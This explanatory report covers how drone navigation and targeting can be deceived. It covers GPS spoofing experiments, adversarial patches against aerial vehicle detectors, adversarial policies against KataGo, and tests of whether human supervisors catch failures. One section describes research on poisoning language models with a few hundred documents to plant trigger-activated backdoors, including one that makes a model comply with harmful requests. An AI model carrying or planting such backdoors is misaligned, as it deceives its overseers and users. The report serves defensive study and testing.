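Another remedy is to check less often. Bhatti and Humphreys found that no single innovation stands out if the checks are too close together, but an attacker can finish between checks if they are too far apart. In the example, comparing each fix with a prediction made 100 updates earlier would reveal a 50 m gap, as obvious as the sudden jump. The drone would need inertial sensors that stay accurate for that long without satellites. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), most small commercial drones either navigate by satellite alone or lack backup sensors good enough for extended flight without satellite navigation.

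### The drone at White Sands

Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin ran the best-known test of false navigation signals on a drone at White Sands Missile Range on June 19, 2012. Iran's disputed claim to have captured an American spy drone with such signals had drawn their attention to the problem, and the US Department of Homeland Security then invited them to the range.

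*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a Hornet Mini, a rotorcraft about five feet long that weighed around 10 pounds. Its Kalman filter combined satellite fixes with readings from inertial sensors, a magnetometer and an altimeter. WNCG, the university's wireless research group, reports in *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) that the aircraft cost $80,000 and that police forces used the type.

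The team began transmitting false navigation signals from a hilltop 620 m away while the drone hovered about 60 feet up. The signals immediately captured the drone's receiver. The team then used them to indicate a false velocity, and the autopilot moved the drone in the opposite direction to compensate. In the last three demonstrations, signals falsely indicating a climb made the drone descend sharply.

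The Hornet Mini descended even though it ignored the height in its satellite fixes and measured height directly only with its altimeter. Its filter used satellite velocity to predict the next height, so the false climb still affected the height estimate. An independent sensor therefore gives less protection than it seems to if the attacker's data can reach the same estimate by another route. The simulation study *Drones in Distress* (Eldosouky, Ferdowsi and Saad, 2019) assumes that false signals cannot affect a drone's altitude at all.

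WNCG reports that a safety pilot took manual control just before the drone hit the ground. This human correction took place under very favourable conditions. The pilot could see the aircraft, had a working control link and was there because the team expected trouble. An operator looking at a map a hundred kilometres away would have had none of these advantages.

The team could make the drone descend, but steering it somewhere would have been much harder. Once false signals replace real ones, the autopilot can no longer correct its own errors, so the attacker has to correct them. Shepard and colleagues write that this requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres in real time, understanding how its autopilot reacts and estimating where it is trying to go. Across their tests at White Sands and on campus, they achieved short-term control in three dimensions. Inside GNSS's *GPS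 Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* adds that the drone was difficult to keep in the transmitter's line of sight when it dipped.

In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) distinguish overt attacks, in which the attacker does not try to avoid detection, from covert ones, which must get past both the receiver's own checks and a filter with access to other sensors. Their analysis and simulations suggest that a captured drone could fly far from its flight plan without raising alarms. Their field test achieved only "rudimentary control" of a rotorcraft and, according to the abstract, ended in navigation errors that caused it to crash. This is hard to reconcile with the 2012 account, in which a safety pilot rescued the aircraft, unless the two describe different flights or the abstract describes what would have happened without the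 pilot.

Staying covert also restricts what the attacker can do. In the model of Eldosouky and colleagues, each false position must lie within a fixed distance of the drone's real one, or the fault detector will react. Sometimes no position within that distance would send the drone where the attacker wants, so the attacker has to settle for the closest available direction. An army defending a bridge may not mind, since it only needs the weapon to miss. Sending the weapon to a particular wrong target would require the control that the Texas team found difficult.

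### The yacht in the Mediterranean

A year later the team tried a slower deception on a ship with people at the helm, the 65-metre yacht *White Rose of Drachs*, which was sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. According to UT Austin, the experiment took place about 30 miles off the Italian coast. The researchers transmitted false signals from the upper deck to the ship's two satellite antennas, and no alarm went off.

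The captain and crew steered to keep the ship's displayed position within 200 m of the planned line. Bhatti and Humphreys made the displayed position drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, slowly enough to pass for an ocean current. The captain corrected for the apparent current and so steered the ship off course himself. Once the ship was 200 m from the planned line, the researchers raised the drift to 2 metres per second, and at 700 m they let it continue on a parallel track.

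Humphreys told Inside GNSS that everyone could feel the ship turn, but "the chart display and the crew saw only a straight line". Corrections for wind and current are routine at sea, so a slight turn would not have seemed strange. According to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*, the crew knew about the experiment in advance, but with no land in sight they could not detect the changes in course. Radar would not have helped, because the coast was beyond its range of roughly 20 km.

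The researchers later ran their detector five times on the yacht's recorded data, with a check every 250 seconds and a different starting moment for each run. It never caught the slow drift before the yacht was 200 m off course. At 0.5 metres per second, the yacht drifted that far in under seven minutes, which left time for only one or two checks. The detector caught the faster drift before the yacht was 700 m off course in four of the five runs. It might have done better with a working speed log, but the yacht's was broken, so the researchers had to assume a constant speed.

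Their calculations suggest that the result was not just bad luck. For the worst attack they considered, the chance of drifting 200 m without detection was about 0.9. In another scenario, the chance was about 0.67 with a limit of 3 km and a check about every 100 minutes, and close to zero with a limit of 7 km or more. The detector is therefore useful in open ocean but nearly useless when a ship is approaching a harbour. A drone that has to hit a particular building is more like the ship near the harbour, although it has different sensors and meets different disturbances.

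Ships began carrying backup receivers as standard after a loose antenna cable sent the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* 31 km off course and onto shoals in 1995. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that false signals would affect the main and backup units equally, so a second receiver does not solve the problem.

### How much the tests say about weapons

Both tests used real vehicles with their normal navigation equipment, so they are good evidence that false signals can mislead a complete system and not just a receiver on a bench. However, conditions favoured the attacker. In the drone test, the researchers owned the drone, knew where it was and had it hover in view of their transmitter. The trade publication Unmanned Systems Technology, in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), calls it an "unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". In the yacht test, the transmitter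 was on board. Humphreys said the team could have done the same from miles away, but the experiment did not test this. He also considered a ship an easier target than a drone, because ordinary radar can track a ship closely while small drones are hard to follow.

The most important difference from military systems is that both vehicles used civil signals, which are unencrypted and publicly documented, while many military receivers use encrypted ones. Neither vehicle carried a weapon or was looking for a target, so the tests show a loss of control but not an unintended engagement. The tests are also more than a decade old. Wartime spoofing is more relevant to today's weapons, though its effects are much harder to measure.

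### Detecting interference

*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) surveys about five years of work on defences. According to the survey, software can already detect jamming very well. When Alkhatib and colleagues compared machine-learning methods, the best detector had an accuracy of 98.9% and a false alarm rate of 0.28%.

Detecting a jammer does not restore the drone's position. Borio and colleagues tested a commercial receiver under two levels of strong jamming, and it gave valid positions only 16% of the time at one level and 14% at the other. A receiver that uses several countries' satellites has more signals to choose from, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* notes that a powerful enough broadband jammer can block them all at once.

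False signals are harder to detect. Zeng and colleagues report these results for software that looks for oddities in the received signals:

| Detector | Test | Detection accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Drone flights at various speeds and heights | Over 95% | 5% |
| Fang and colleagues | A standard set of attack data from Texas | 87% | 1% |
| Sun and colleagues | One scenario from the same set | 95% | 1% |

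These figures make detection look more practical than it is. A drone that ran a check once a second with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 180 false alarms an hour with no enemy present, and 36 even at a 1% rate. Software can require several alarms in a row before it reacts, but that gives the attacker more time. Bhatti and Humphreys allowed their ship detector only one false alarm a month, which is partly why it missed the slow drift.

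An operator with live video could investigate individual alarms, though not all 180. A drone operating alone must either stop using satellite navigation whenever an alarm sounds, which an enemy could trigger deliberately, or sometimes continue using a false position.

The rates also apply only to the attacks each team tried. Zeng and colleagues describe newer covert attacks designed to pass the filter's own checks. Gao and colleagues shifted a drone's heading by 1.13 degrees over 670 seconds without triggering an alarm, an error that would put it about 20 m off course for every kilometre flown. In road tests, Geng and colleagues moved a vehicle's calculated position by 157 m within 100 seconds, although its navigation system combined satellite and inertial data.

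### Defences and what still defeats them

Other defences are meant to keep out false signals or give the drone another way to navigate. Each has drawbacks, and an enemy can still get past it.

| Defence | Main cost | What still defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted or digitally signed signals | Special receivers and, for military signals, secret keys | Jamming, or genuine signals replayed with a delay |
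| Directional antennas | Weight, power, computing and money | Very strong jamming, or interference from many directions |
| Inertial sensors | High price for sensors that stay accurate | A drift slow enough to look like sensor error |
| Camera navigation | Onboard computing and, for some methods, stored images | Darkness, cloud, featureless ground or an altered scene |
| Comparison with nearby drones | Radio links between the drones | Jamming of those links, or a false signal that shifts every drone equally |

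The American military's encrypted M-code lacks the weakness that the Texas team exploited, because nobody can predict the signal without the key. Europe's Galileo system now gives civil users weaker protection by digitally signing the data its satellites broadcast. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues called for a similar signature on American civil signals, but the proposal had no dedicated funding.

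Zeng and colleagues judge that these methods significantly reduce the risk of tampering, but they also describe replay attacks that can work against encrypted military signals. Without breaking the encryption, an attacker can rebroadcast a genuine signal after a delay, which gives the receiver a false distance to the satellite. Encryption also does not stop jamming, and a drone that switches to civil signals when it loses the military ones can again be deceived by fake signals.

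Directional antennas can reduce jamming because satellites are spread across the sky, while a jammer is usually on the ground and in one direction. An array of several small antennas can detect the direction of interference and reduce its sensitivity there. The American Gray Eagle drone carries such an array. Simpler designs use metal shielding to block signals from low angles, or an extra antenna pointed at the ground to detect jammers.

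Two receivers, each with its own antenna, can also expose false signals if they sit a fixed distance apart, because real signals give them different positions while a single false transmission gives them almost the same one. On a small drone, the receivers may be only half a metre apart. Position fixes with errors of 3 m can't reliably measure that distance, so the drone has to compare the radio waves themselves, which is more precise. Bhatti and Humphreys considered two antennas especially promising for ships, where size and cost matter less than on small drones. Eldosouky and colleagues note that each additional antenna forces the attacker to add a transmitter.

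Radio interference does not affect inertial sensors, so they provide independent navigation data until the navigation filter starts correcting them with false satellite positions. According to *SSD* (2025), a paper on attacks against drone route planning, earlier research on self-driving cars found that combining satellite, inertial and laser scanner data made a constant false offset much less effective, but did not stop attacks designed to exploit uncertainty in the software that combines the data.

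A camera is probably the closest substitute for an operator watching the video, because the drone can use it to compare its supposed position with the ground below. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), on the security of electric passenger aircraft, lists cameras, laser sensors and inertial sensors as ways to cross-check satellite fixes. Some camera systems only measure how the scene moves, so their errors accumulate like those of inertial sensors. Others match the view to stored images and can recover a true position if the ground is recognisable and resembles the images. Zeng and colleagues regard inertial and camera-based navigation as short-term support, and satellites as the only workable source of precise positions over long periods.

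Drones flying in a group can also check one another by measuring the distances between them. In simulations by Eldosouky and colleagues, a drone under attack used its neighbours' true positions to find its own, which made capture less likely. This fails if the neighbours' positions are false too. If a false signal shifts every drone's calculated position by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between those positions stay the same. Ceccato and colleagues designed an attack of this kind, which would lead a whole formation to a false destination without triggering its consistency checks. Such an attack would cause the simultaneous failure that worries Scharre. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this weakness a "structural blind spot" and considers defences that tie the group to an absolute reference. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms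 through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) examines whether the attack can be detected from the way signals from a single transmitter reach drones in different places.

A drone that detects interference still doesn't know its position. Most commercial models follow a fixed rule when they lose satellite navigation, and either hover or return home. Zeng and colleagues describe a method that uses motion data recorded during the flight to reconstruct a safe route back. A one-way strike drone can't hover or fly back for long. It can continue on inertial sensors with a growing error, navigate by camera, or abandon the attack. If it has no radio link, its designers must choose between these options before it takes off.

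## Experiments on deceiving machine perception and learned behaviour

When a drone loses its satellite position and radio link, its camera is often its best remaining source of information, and no operator can check the recognition model's output. Researchers have tried evasion attacks, data poisoning and behavioural exploitation on software that learns from examples, but they have mostly not tested whether a person looking at the same scene would have noticed the attack.

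### Why a recogniser can be confidently wrong

A recognition model is a long calculation that turns the brightness of an image's pixels into a score for each possible label. Engineers supply thousands of labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores mostly match the labels. Because the engineers do not define what a car is, the model can rely on any pattern that separates cars from other things in those pictures, even one a person would not use.

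The model's "confidence" is a rescaled score that shows how far the result falls to one side of the boundary between "car" and "not car". It does not measure whether the image resembles anything in the training data, so the classifiers in Scharre's example could be almost certain that static-like patterns were animals.

A simple model shows how tiny changes to an image can add up. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.004 or −0.004 and adds up the results. A picture of a car scores +2, which the usual logistic formula converts to a confidence of 88%.

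An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00004, but 100,000 of them lower it by 4, to −2. The confidence falls to 12%, although a person would probably see no difference. Random changes of the same size would almost cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against a calculated change.

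Real networks are more complicated but have the same weakness. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first showing that changes invisible to the human eye can make a network give wrong labels with high confidence.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, write the general form of an evasion attack like this:

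maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all changes *δ* in the set *Δ*

Here *x* is the image, *y* the correct label and *f* the model. *L* measures how wrong the model's output is, and *Δ* contains the changes the attacker can make. In the simple example, *Δ* allowed a tiny change to every pixel. For an attacker who can only stick a poster on a car roof, *Δ* allows large changes inside the poster and none outside it.

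Changing every pixel usually requires access to the image after the camera has taken it, so the poster is the more realistic method for an enemy on the ground. It is also harder, because one printed pattern has to work from many positions and in changing light.

### Printed patches on real cars

Du and colleagues ran one of the first tests of such patches on real cars seen from above. They attacked a version of YOLOv3, a widely used public detector, that they had trained on overhead pictures of cars. They knew everything about the model, including its weights. They printed patterns of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, put them on the roofs of three cars, and filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone.

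The detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and users normally count only objects that score at least 0.5. The table shows how much of its usual score each car kept with a patch on its roof.

| Car | Camera height | Parked in sun | Parked in shade | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 40 m | 25% | 26% | 34% |
| White | 40 m | 29% | 20% | 29% |
| Grey | 60 m | 51% | – | – |
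| White | 60 m | 75% | – | – |
| Blue | 60 m | – | 21% | – |

From a height of 40 m, the patches worked in sun and shade and on moving cars. At 60 m, they lowered the detector's scores for the grey and white cars much less, but the team also used different patches and a different camera, so height may not be the only reason. Cars without patches scored above 0.9 in the team's sample picture of the 60 m scene. If the white car also scored that high without a patch, its average with a patch would have been almost 0.7, and the detector would usually still have found it.

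The team also laid patterned strips on the ground around a car. In simulation these worked better than roof patches, but outdoors they worked less well. At 40 m in the sun, the grey car kept 43% of its score and the white car kept 75%.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats the 2021 physical results of Du and colleagues, which it cites, so it is not an independent replication. In its new simulations, a calculated patch on each car roof cut the detector's mean average precision, a measure that counts both missed cars and false alarms, from 56% to 6%. A random pattern cut it to 20%, so covering part of the roof with almost any pattern caused much of the drop.

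Wang and colleagues tested printed patches on three versions of YOLOv3, using the 2021 street scene and its training pictures. The attacker in their test designed the patch for the first version without knowing how the defender had trained the others.

| Version of the detector | Average confidence, no patch | Average confidence, printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| No training on this street | 0.83 | 0.01 |
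| Ordinary extra training on this street | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Extra training with the ARMOR method | 0.92 | 0.75 |

These are confidence scores, not detection rates. The middle version's scores varied so widely that it must still have found the car in some frames. But extra training on local pictures did not remove the weakness carried over from the original model.

ARMOR, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, blacks out the background during part of the training and puts random patches on the cars, so that the model learns from the car itself, even when part of it is covered. When the team filmed palm-sized model cars that moved fast enough to blur, the ARMOR version averaged 0.65 without a patch, against 0.95 for the version with ordinary extra training. With a patch, the ordinary version dropped to 0.23 and the ARMOR version only to 0.59.

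None of these teams tested human observers. A person watching the original video would probably see a car with a strange poster on its roof, because the patch leaves the car's outline and shadow unchanged. Attackers can make the patch less conspicuous, and researchers have designed one that looks like rust, but this doesn't disguise the car.

The operator does have to look at the whole picture, though, because a detector usually draws boxes around the objects it finds, and a car it has missed has no box. An operator who checks only the boxes would catch a false label but overlook the missed car.

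All these patches hide vehicles, so an armed drone fooled by one would most likely fly past its target. An unintended engagement requires a different error, such as labelling a bus as a tank or missing a marking that should make the weapon hold its fire. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches made an image classifier give any label the attacker chose, and one demonstration used traffic signs. That work makes such errors plausible in a weapon, but none of the tests on vehicles covered them.

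### Distance, angle and light

A patch works only if the camera can resolve its pattern. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed their patches around this limit in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. If each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, a patch 2 m wide is about 36 pixels across, and finer detail blurs. They also printed and scanned 216 colour samples to learn which colours their printer could produce.

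Most of the tests were run in simulation, against a model that labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes around objects. Viewed from almost directly above, the patch succeeded 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 m, 18% at 30 to 40 m and 4% at 50 to 63 m. Success also fell as the viewing angle widened, from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light had less effect, with success rates between 11% and 17% from morning to evening.

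These height limits depend on the camera, because the patch's effect depends on how many pixels cover it. A camera with a longer lens would capture the pattern clearly from further away, so it might be easier to fool at that distance.

The same patch had almost no effect on detectors of the kind Du and colleagues attacked. Shrestha and colleagues compared it with an ordinary decal of the same size and found that the calculated pattern raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. Between half and nine-tenths of the patch's apparent success came from simply having a decal on the roof. Researchers who leave out this comparison may credit the pattern with an effect that an ordinary decal would also have had.

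For a physical test, the team put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to real flying heights. In 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated range, the decal never hid the vehicle. These failures do not rule out the 12.1% success rate predicted by the simulation, because even a patch that worked 13.3% of the time would fail 21 times in a row in about one series out of 20 (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05). The only success came from closer range, where the simulation also suggests that patches work best.

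Shrestha and colleagues point out that two other studies found printed patches weaker than simulated ones. In one, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work had suggested. The other, by Woo and Lee, takes its figures from physical tests by Du and colleagues, so it does not count as a new experiment.

Painting the whole vehicle covers more of it than a patch does, but the effect still depends on the viewing angle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found in simulations that calculated camouflage hid vehicles better from steep angles than from low ones, where the tyres stayed visible and made the vehicle much easier to detect.

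If these results carry over to weapons, how easily a drone is deceived would depend heavily on its flight path. A drone that circles at a distance would see a vehicle from many angles at which the deception fails. One that looks straight down from low altitude would be the easiest to deceive.

### What the attacker has to know

Du and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the model to measure the worst case. They consider such access realistic if the defender uses a public model or the attacker can get hold of the detector and reverse-engineer it. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to do the latter.

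An attacker with only partial knowledge of a model can still deceive it, as the second row of Wang and colleagues' results shows. But a patch often loses much of its strength against a different model. When the team tried the YOLOv3 patch in simulation on a much smaller detector, one small enough for drones, average confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55, still above the usual detection threshold. Shrestha and colleagues designed a patch that raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points over a plain decal against the model it was designed for, but by only about 3 points against another model.

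An army can therefore make these attacks harder by keeping its models secret, replacing them often and not running the same one on every drone.

Attackers can also adapt to a defence. When Wang and colleagues designed simulated patches specifically against the defended models, the other defences they tested averaged between 0.14 and 0.30. ARMOR did better, averaging 0.62, but after the researchers varied their method, the best attack reduced this to 0.48, just below the threshold.

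### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons a model's training data often wants to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. For example, the attacker might add pictures of tanks with a yellow stripe and label them as lorries. The model would still recognise ordinary tanks, so it would pass a test that contained no yellow stripes.

The most thorough experiment on how much poisoned data an attacker needs used language models, which learn to produce text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, describe it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable numbers each, on text that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

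Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The aim was to train a model that would write normally until somebody typed the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by how unpredictable the model's writing became after the trigger. On their scale, an increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the increase exceeded 200 in models trained on 250 or more poisoned documents.

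Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training text. For the largest models, 250 documents came to about 420,000 word fragments out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Their smaller experiments suggest that the result does not depend on gibberish. They trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and it mostly did not switch after phrases that only resembled the trigger. They trained another model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly it did so depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

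Targeting systems differ from these models in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. An army can choose the pictures it trains a targeting system on, so an attacker who wanted to poison them would need an insider, a supplier or a public image collection that the army reuses.

The figure of 250 does not transfer to image recognisers either. Wang and colleagues had only 780 training pictures of their street, so 250 poisoned ones would have been almost a third of the collection. An experiment on text cannot show whether a smaller number would be enough to poison a recogniser.

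Another difference is that a typed trigger reaches a language model exactly as the attacker wrote it, while a physical trigger, such as a stripe on a tank, has to remain recognisable through haze, from an odd angle and at a distance. Physical triggers may therefore suffer from some of the problems that weaken printed patches.

The lesson about testing applies better to military systems. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to try it by chance, and a good score on ordinary pictures does not show whether a recogniser has a backdoor. Adding more clean data may also protect the recogniser less than expected.

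An operator watching the video might notice the wrong label on the striped tank, but it would look like an ordinary mistake and give the operator no reason to distrust the other drones. Whoever checks the training data is best placed to find the poisoned examples. One person can look through 780 pictures in an afternoon, but 260 billion fragments of text are too many for anyone to read.

### Superhuman programs with blind spots

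Some models learn how to act as well as what to recognise, and an opponent can exploit this learned behaviour. The board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, is well suited to testing this because the best programs play far better than any person and an opponent can influence them only through legal moves.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that learned specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker leads KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. More computing time does not fix this weakness, as the attacker could still win when KataGo took up to 10 million search steps before each move.

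A Go expert on the research team learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so KataGo was not the only program with this weakness.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an attacking program, after further training, won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. KataGo's main developer added positions from the new attacks to the training data in February 2024. Another attacking program then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo took 65,536 search steps per move.

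Those win rates are lower than the original attack's against an undefended KataGo, so the training helped. But each round mainly taught the program to handle known attacks, and a variation with a differently shaped ring still worked.

KataGo is a real example of the earlier point that averages can hide a danger. It makes far fewer mistakes overall than any human player, but an opponent can steer the game towards the positions it misjudges.

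Go also provides unusually good evidence that a less skilled person could catch a machine's error. According to the 2024 study, the positions that defeat KataGo are "all easy for a human to navigate correctly". This is the researchers' judgement of the positions, not a test of people supervising the program. A supervisor who had watched KataGo win thousands of games with strange-looking moves might well not intervene. The operator of a diving drone also lacks the time to think that Go players have.

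The Go researchers could run KataGo themselves and play against it as often as they liked, on a board where everything is visible. An army looking for such a weakness in an enemy's drones sees only a limited number of flights, unless it captures a drone and can run its software in a simulator.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

Some of the simplest deceptions need no calculation. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre recounts how eight US Marines tested a system for detecting people from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology. Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, identifies the programme as Squad X. According to DARPA's *Squad X* page, the programme develops prototypes to make small infantry units more aware of their surroundings.

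Futurism reported that the Marines spent six days helping to train the system. It then stood in the middle of a roundabout while they tried to get past it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree. According to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, another two hid under a cardboard box, and the man who told Scharre the story said "you could hear them giggling the whole time".

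The system detected none of the eight. Scharre, quoted in Business Insider, says this was because the system had learned to detect people walking, not people somersaulting or disguised as trees. He adds that a human "would have easily seen through" the tricks.

A cardboard box crossing a roundabout looks suspicious even to someone who has never heard of this trick. The system had a label only for people like those in its training pictures, and none for "suspicious".

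This anecdote is weak evidence, though. It comes second-hand from someone identified in the excerpt only as "Phil", and the date of the test is unclear. The Marines also knew unusually well what the system had seen in training. Engineers could presumably fix these failures by adding somersaults and boxes to the training data, but as with KataGo, that helps only with tricks that somebody has already thought of.

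### From laboratory to battlefield

DARPA has also funded research on these attacks. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme mainly produced research tools, including Armory, a public testbed for trying attacks against proposed defences. Such tools make it easier to compare defences fairly, but they do not show what an enemy could do to a complete weapon outdoors.

The programme that followed it, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is meant to find out. DARPA acknowledges on its *SABER* page that researchers usually test poisoning, printed patches and similar attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. It says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". This assessment covers only attacks on AI models, not older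 tricks such as plywood decoys.

DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team, a group authorised to attack its own side's systems as an enemy would. The agency's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme of repeated exercises against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in battlefield-like settings. The chosen systems could enter service within one to three years.

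DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the red team may tamper with the computer environment in which a model runs, as well as try to fool its camera. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said that the military had not fully explored how an enemy could combine different methods. A combined attack could be harder for an operator to catch. Someone watching the video might notice that the software has not drawn a box around a vehicle with an adversarial patch, but not if an intruder has also changed the picture on their screen.

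SABER covers only discriminative AI, the kind that sorts inputs into categories, and excludes language models. Its results should therefore be more relevant to targeting systems than the experiments of Souly and colleagues. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that teams are developing tools to find weaknesses. DARPA accepted proposals until May 2025, so a 24-month programme will probably run until at least mid-2027.

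## Experiments on whether human supervisors notice and correct failures

Many of the deceptions in the previous experiments leave visible signs, such as the wrong road in a drone's video. The protection an operator provides depends on how often people notice them. Few researchers have tested this on drones under attack, and nearly all the relevant experiments used simulations.

### Checking alerts at Duke University

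The most direct test is a 2018 experiment at Duke University. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 each supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. They steered the drones around hazard zones that appeared and vanished at random. When a drone reached a target, they counted the road junctions in its camera image as a stand-in for reconnaissance.

During the sessions, false navigation signals made some of the drones turn at least 30 degrees off course, while the map showed the false position that the drone's receiver reported. Between 10 and 20 seconds later, the software warned the participant of a possible attack. Seven of the 15 warnings in each person's two sessions were false alarms. To check a warning, the participant could compare the map with the drone's camera view, which the attack did not affect. They then either took control of the drone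 and sent it home or dismissed the warning.

Participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. They had practised with the controls beforehand but had no special training in spotting attacks. In 23 of the 72 sessions they judged every warning correctly, and in another 24 they got more than 80% right.

Twelve of the 36 participants permanently lost at least one drone. The published results give this as 17% of participants, but it is a third. The 17% figure fits 12 out of 72 sessions.

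Doubling the number of drones did not significantly affect how well participants judged the warnings. But damage from hazard zones more than doubled, from 9.6 to 31.4 on the team's scale. Participants may have kept up with the warnings by paying less attention to the routes. Those who spent longer counting junctions also tended to judge fewer warnings correctly, which suggests that the reconnaissance work interfered with checking the warnings.

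People who took longer over their checks were wrong more often. The Duke team took this as a sign that early detection is better. But difficult cases may both take longer and produce more mistakes, in which case telling operators to hurry would not help.

### What the alerts did for the participants

An alert prompted every check in this experiment. The designers knew that attention fades during a long watch and that people overlook changes in a scene, but deliberately excluded both problems. The 78% is therefore the success rate of people who already knew which drone to look at and what might be wrong with it. It does not measure how many attacks they would have noticed unprompted.

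The attacks in the Duke experiment were also abrupt. The team chose turns far larger than about 1.8 degrees, the smallest difference in direction that people can detect on average. The covert attack by Gao and colleagues, described earlier, turned a drone by only 1.13 degrees. An operator might still catch such an attack once the drone had drifted far enough to film the wrong street, but the Duke experiment did not include attacks this subtle.

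Real alerts would also include many more false alarms, about 36 an hour in the earlier example of a detector with a 1% false alarm rate. The Duke participants mistook 16% of false alarms for attacks. At that rate, a drone that was not under attack would have about a 1 in 500 chance of completing an hour without its supervisor calling it off (0.84³⁶ ≈ 0.002). Real operators would presumably start to dismiss most alerts and then miss more real attacks.

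The 78% figure, for operators who received an alert, had working video and faced an abrupt attack, is close to the best case in the earlier worked example, a 0.8 chance of stopping the weapon before each shot. But participants in the Duke experiment made one judgement per warning, and someone who had just decided that a drone was healthy had little reason to look again. The experiment is therefore closer to the variant of that example in which a supervisor who misses the deception once never catches it. The expected number of wrong attacks more than tripled in that variant.

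### Student pilots without an alarm

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested how pilots respond to false readings when no alarm sounds. Thirty student pilots flew a simulated Cessna 172 light aircraft through three scenarios in which scripts falsified some of the displays. In the first, false course and distance readings led the pilot towards the wrong airport in Fort Myers. In the second, they led the pilot towards the wrong one of two parallel runways during an approach to Tampa in poor visibility. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

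The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, long enough for a drone flying at 40 metres per second to cover almost 1.9 km. Beginners took about 52 seconds, and the most experienced group took 42.

Pilots who responded did not necessarily understand what was wrong. All the participants seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, and many then looked for evidence that they were right. This confirmation bias was about equally common at every level of experience. However, a single analyst judged it from the pilots' behaviour, and the team treats the finding only as a lead for further research. More experienced pilots handled the scenarios significantly better overall and were more likely to radio for help when unsure.

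The simulator could not falsify the moving map on the second screen, so in the first scenario pilots could discover the deception by comparing the two displays. They spent about 71% of their viewing time on the main flight instruments and related readings. An independent source of correct information helps only if the operator looks at it and believes it over the incorrect display.

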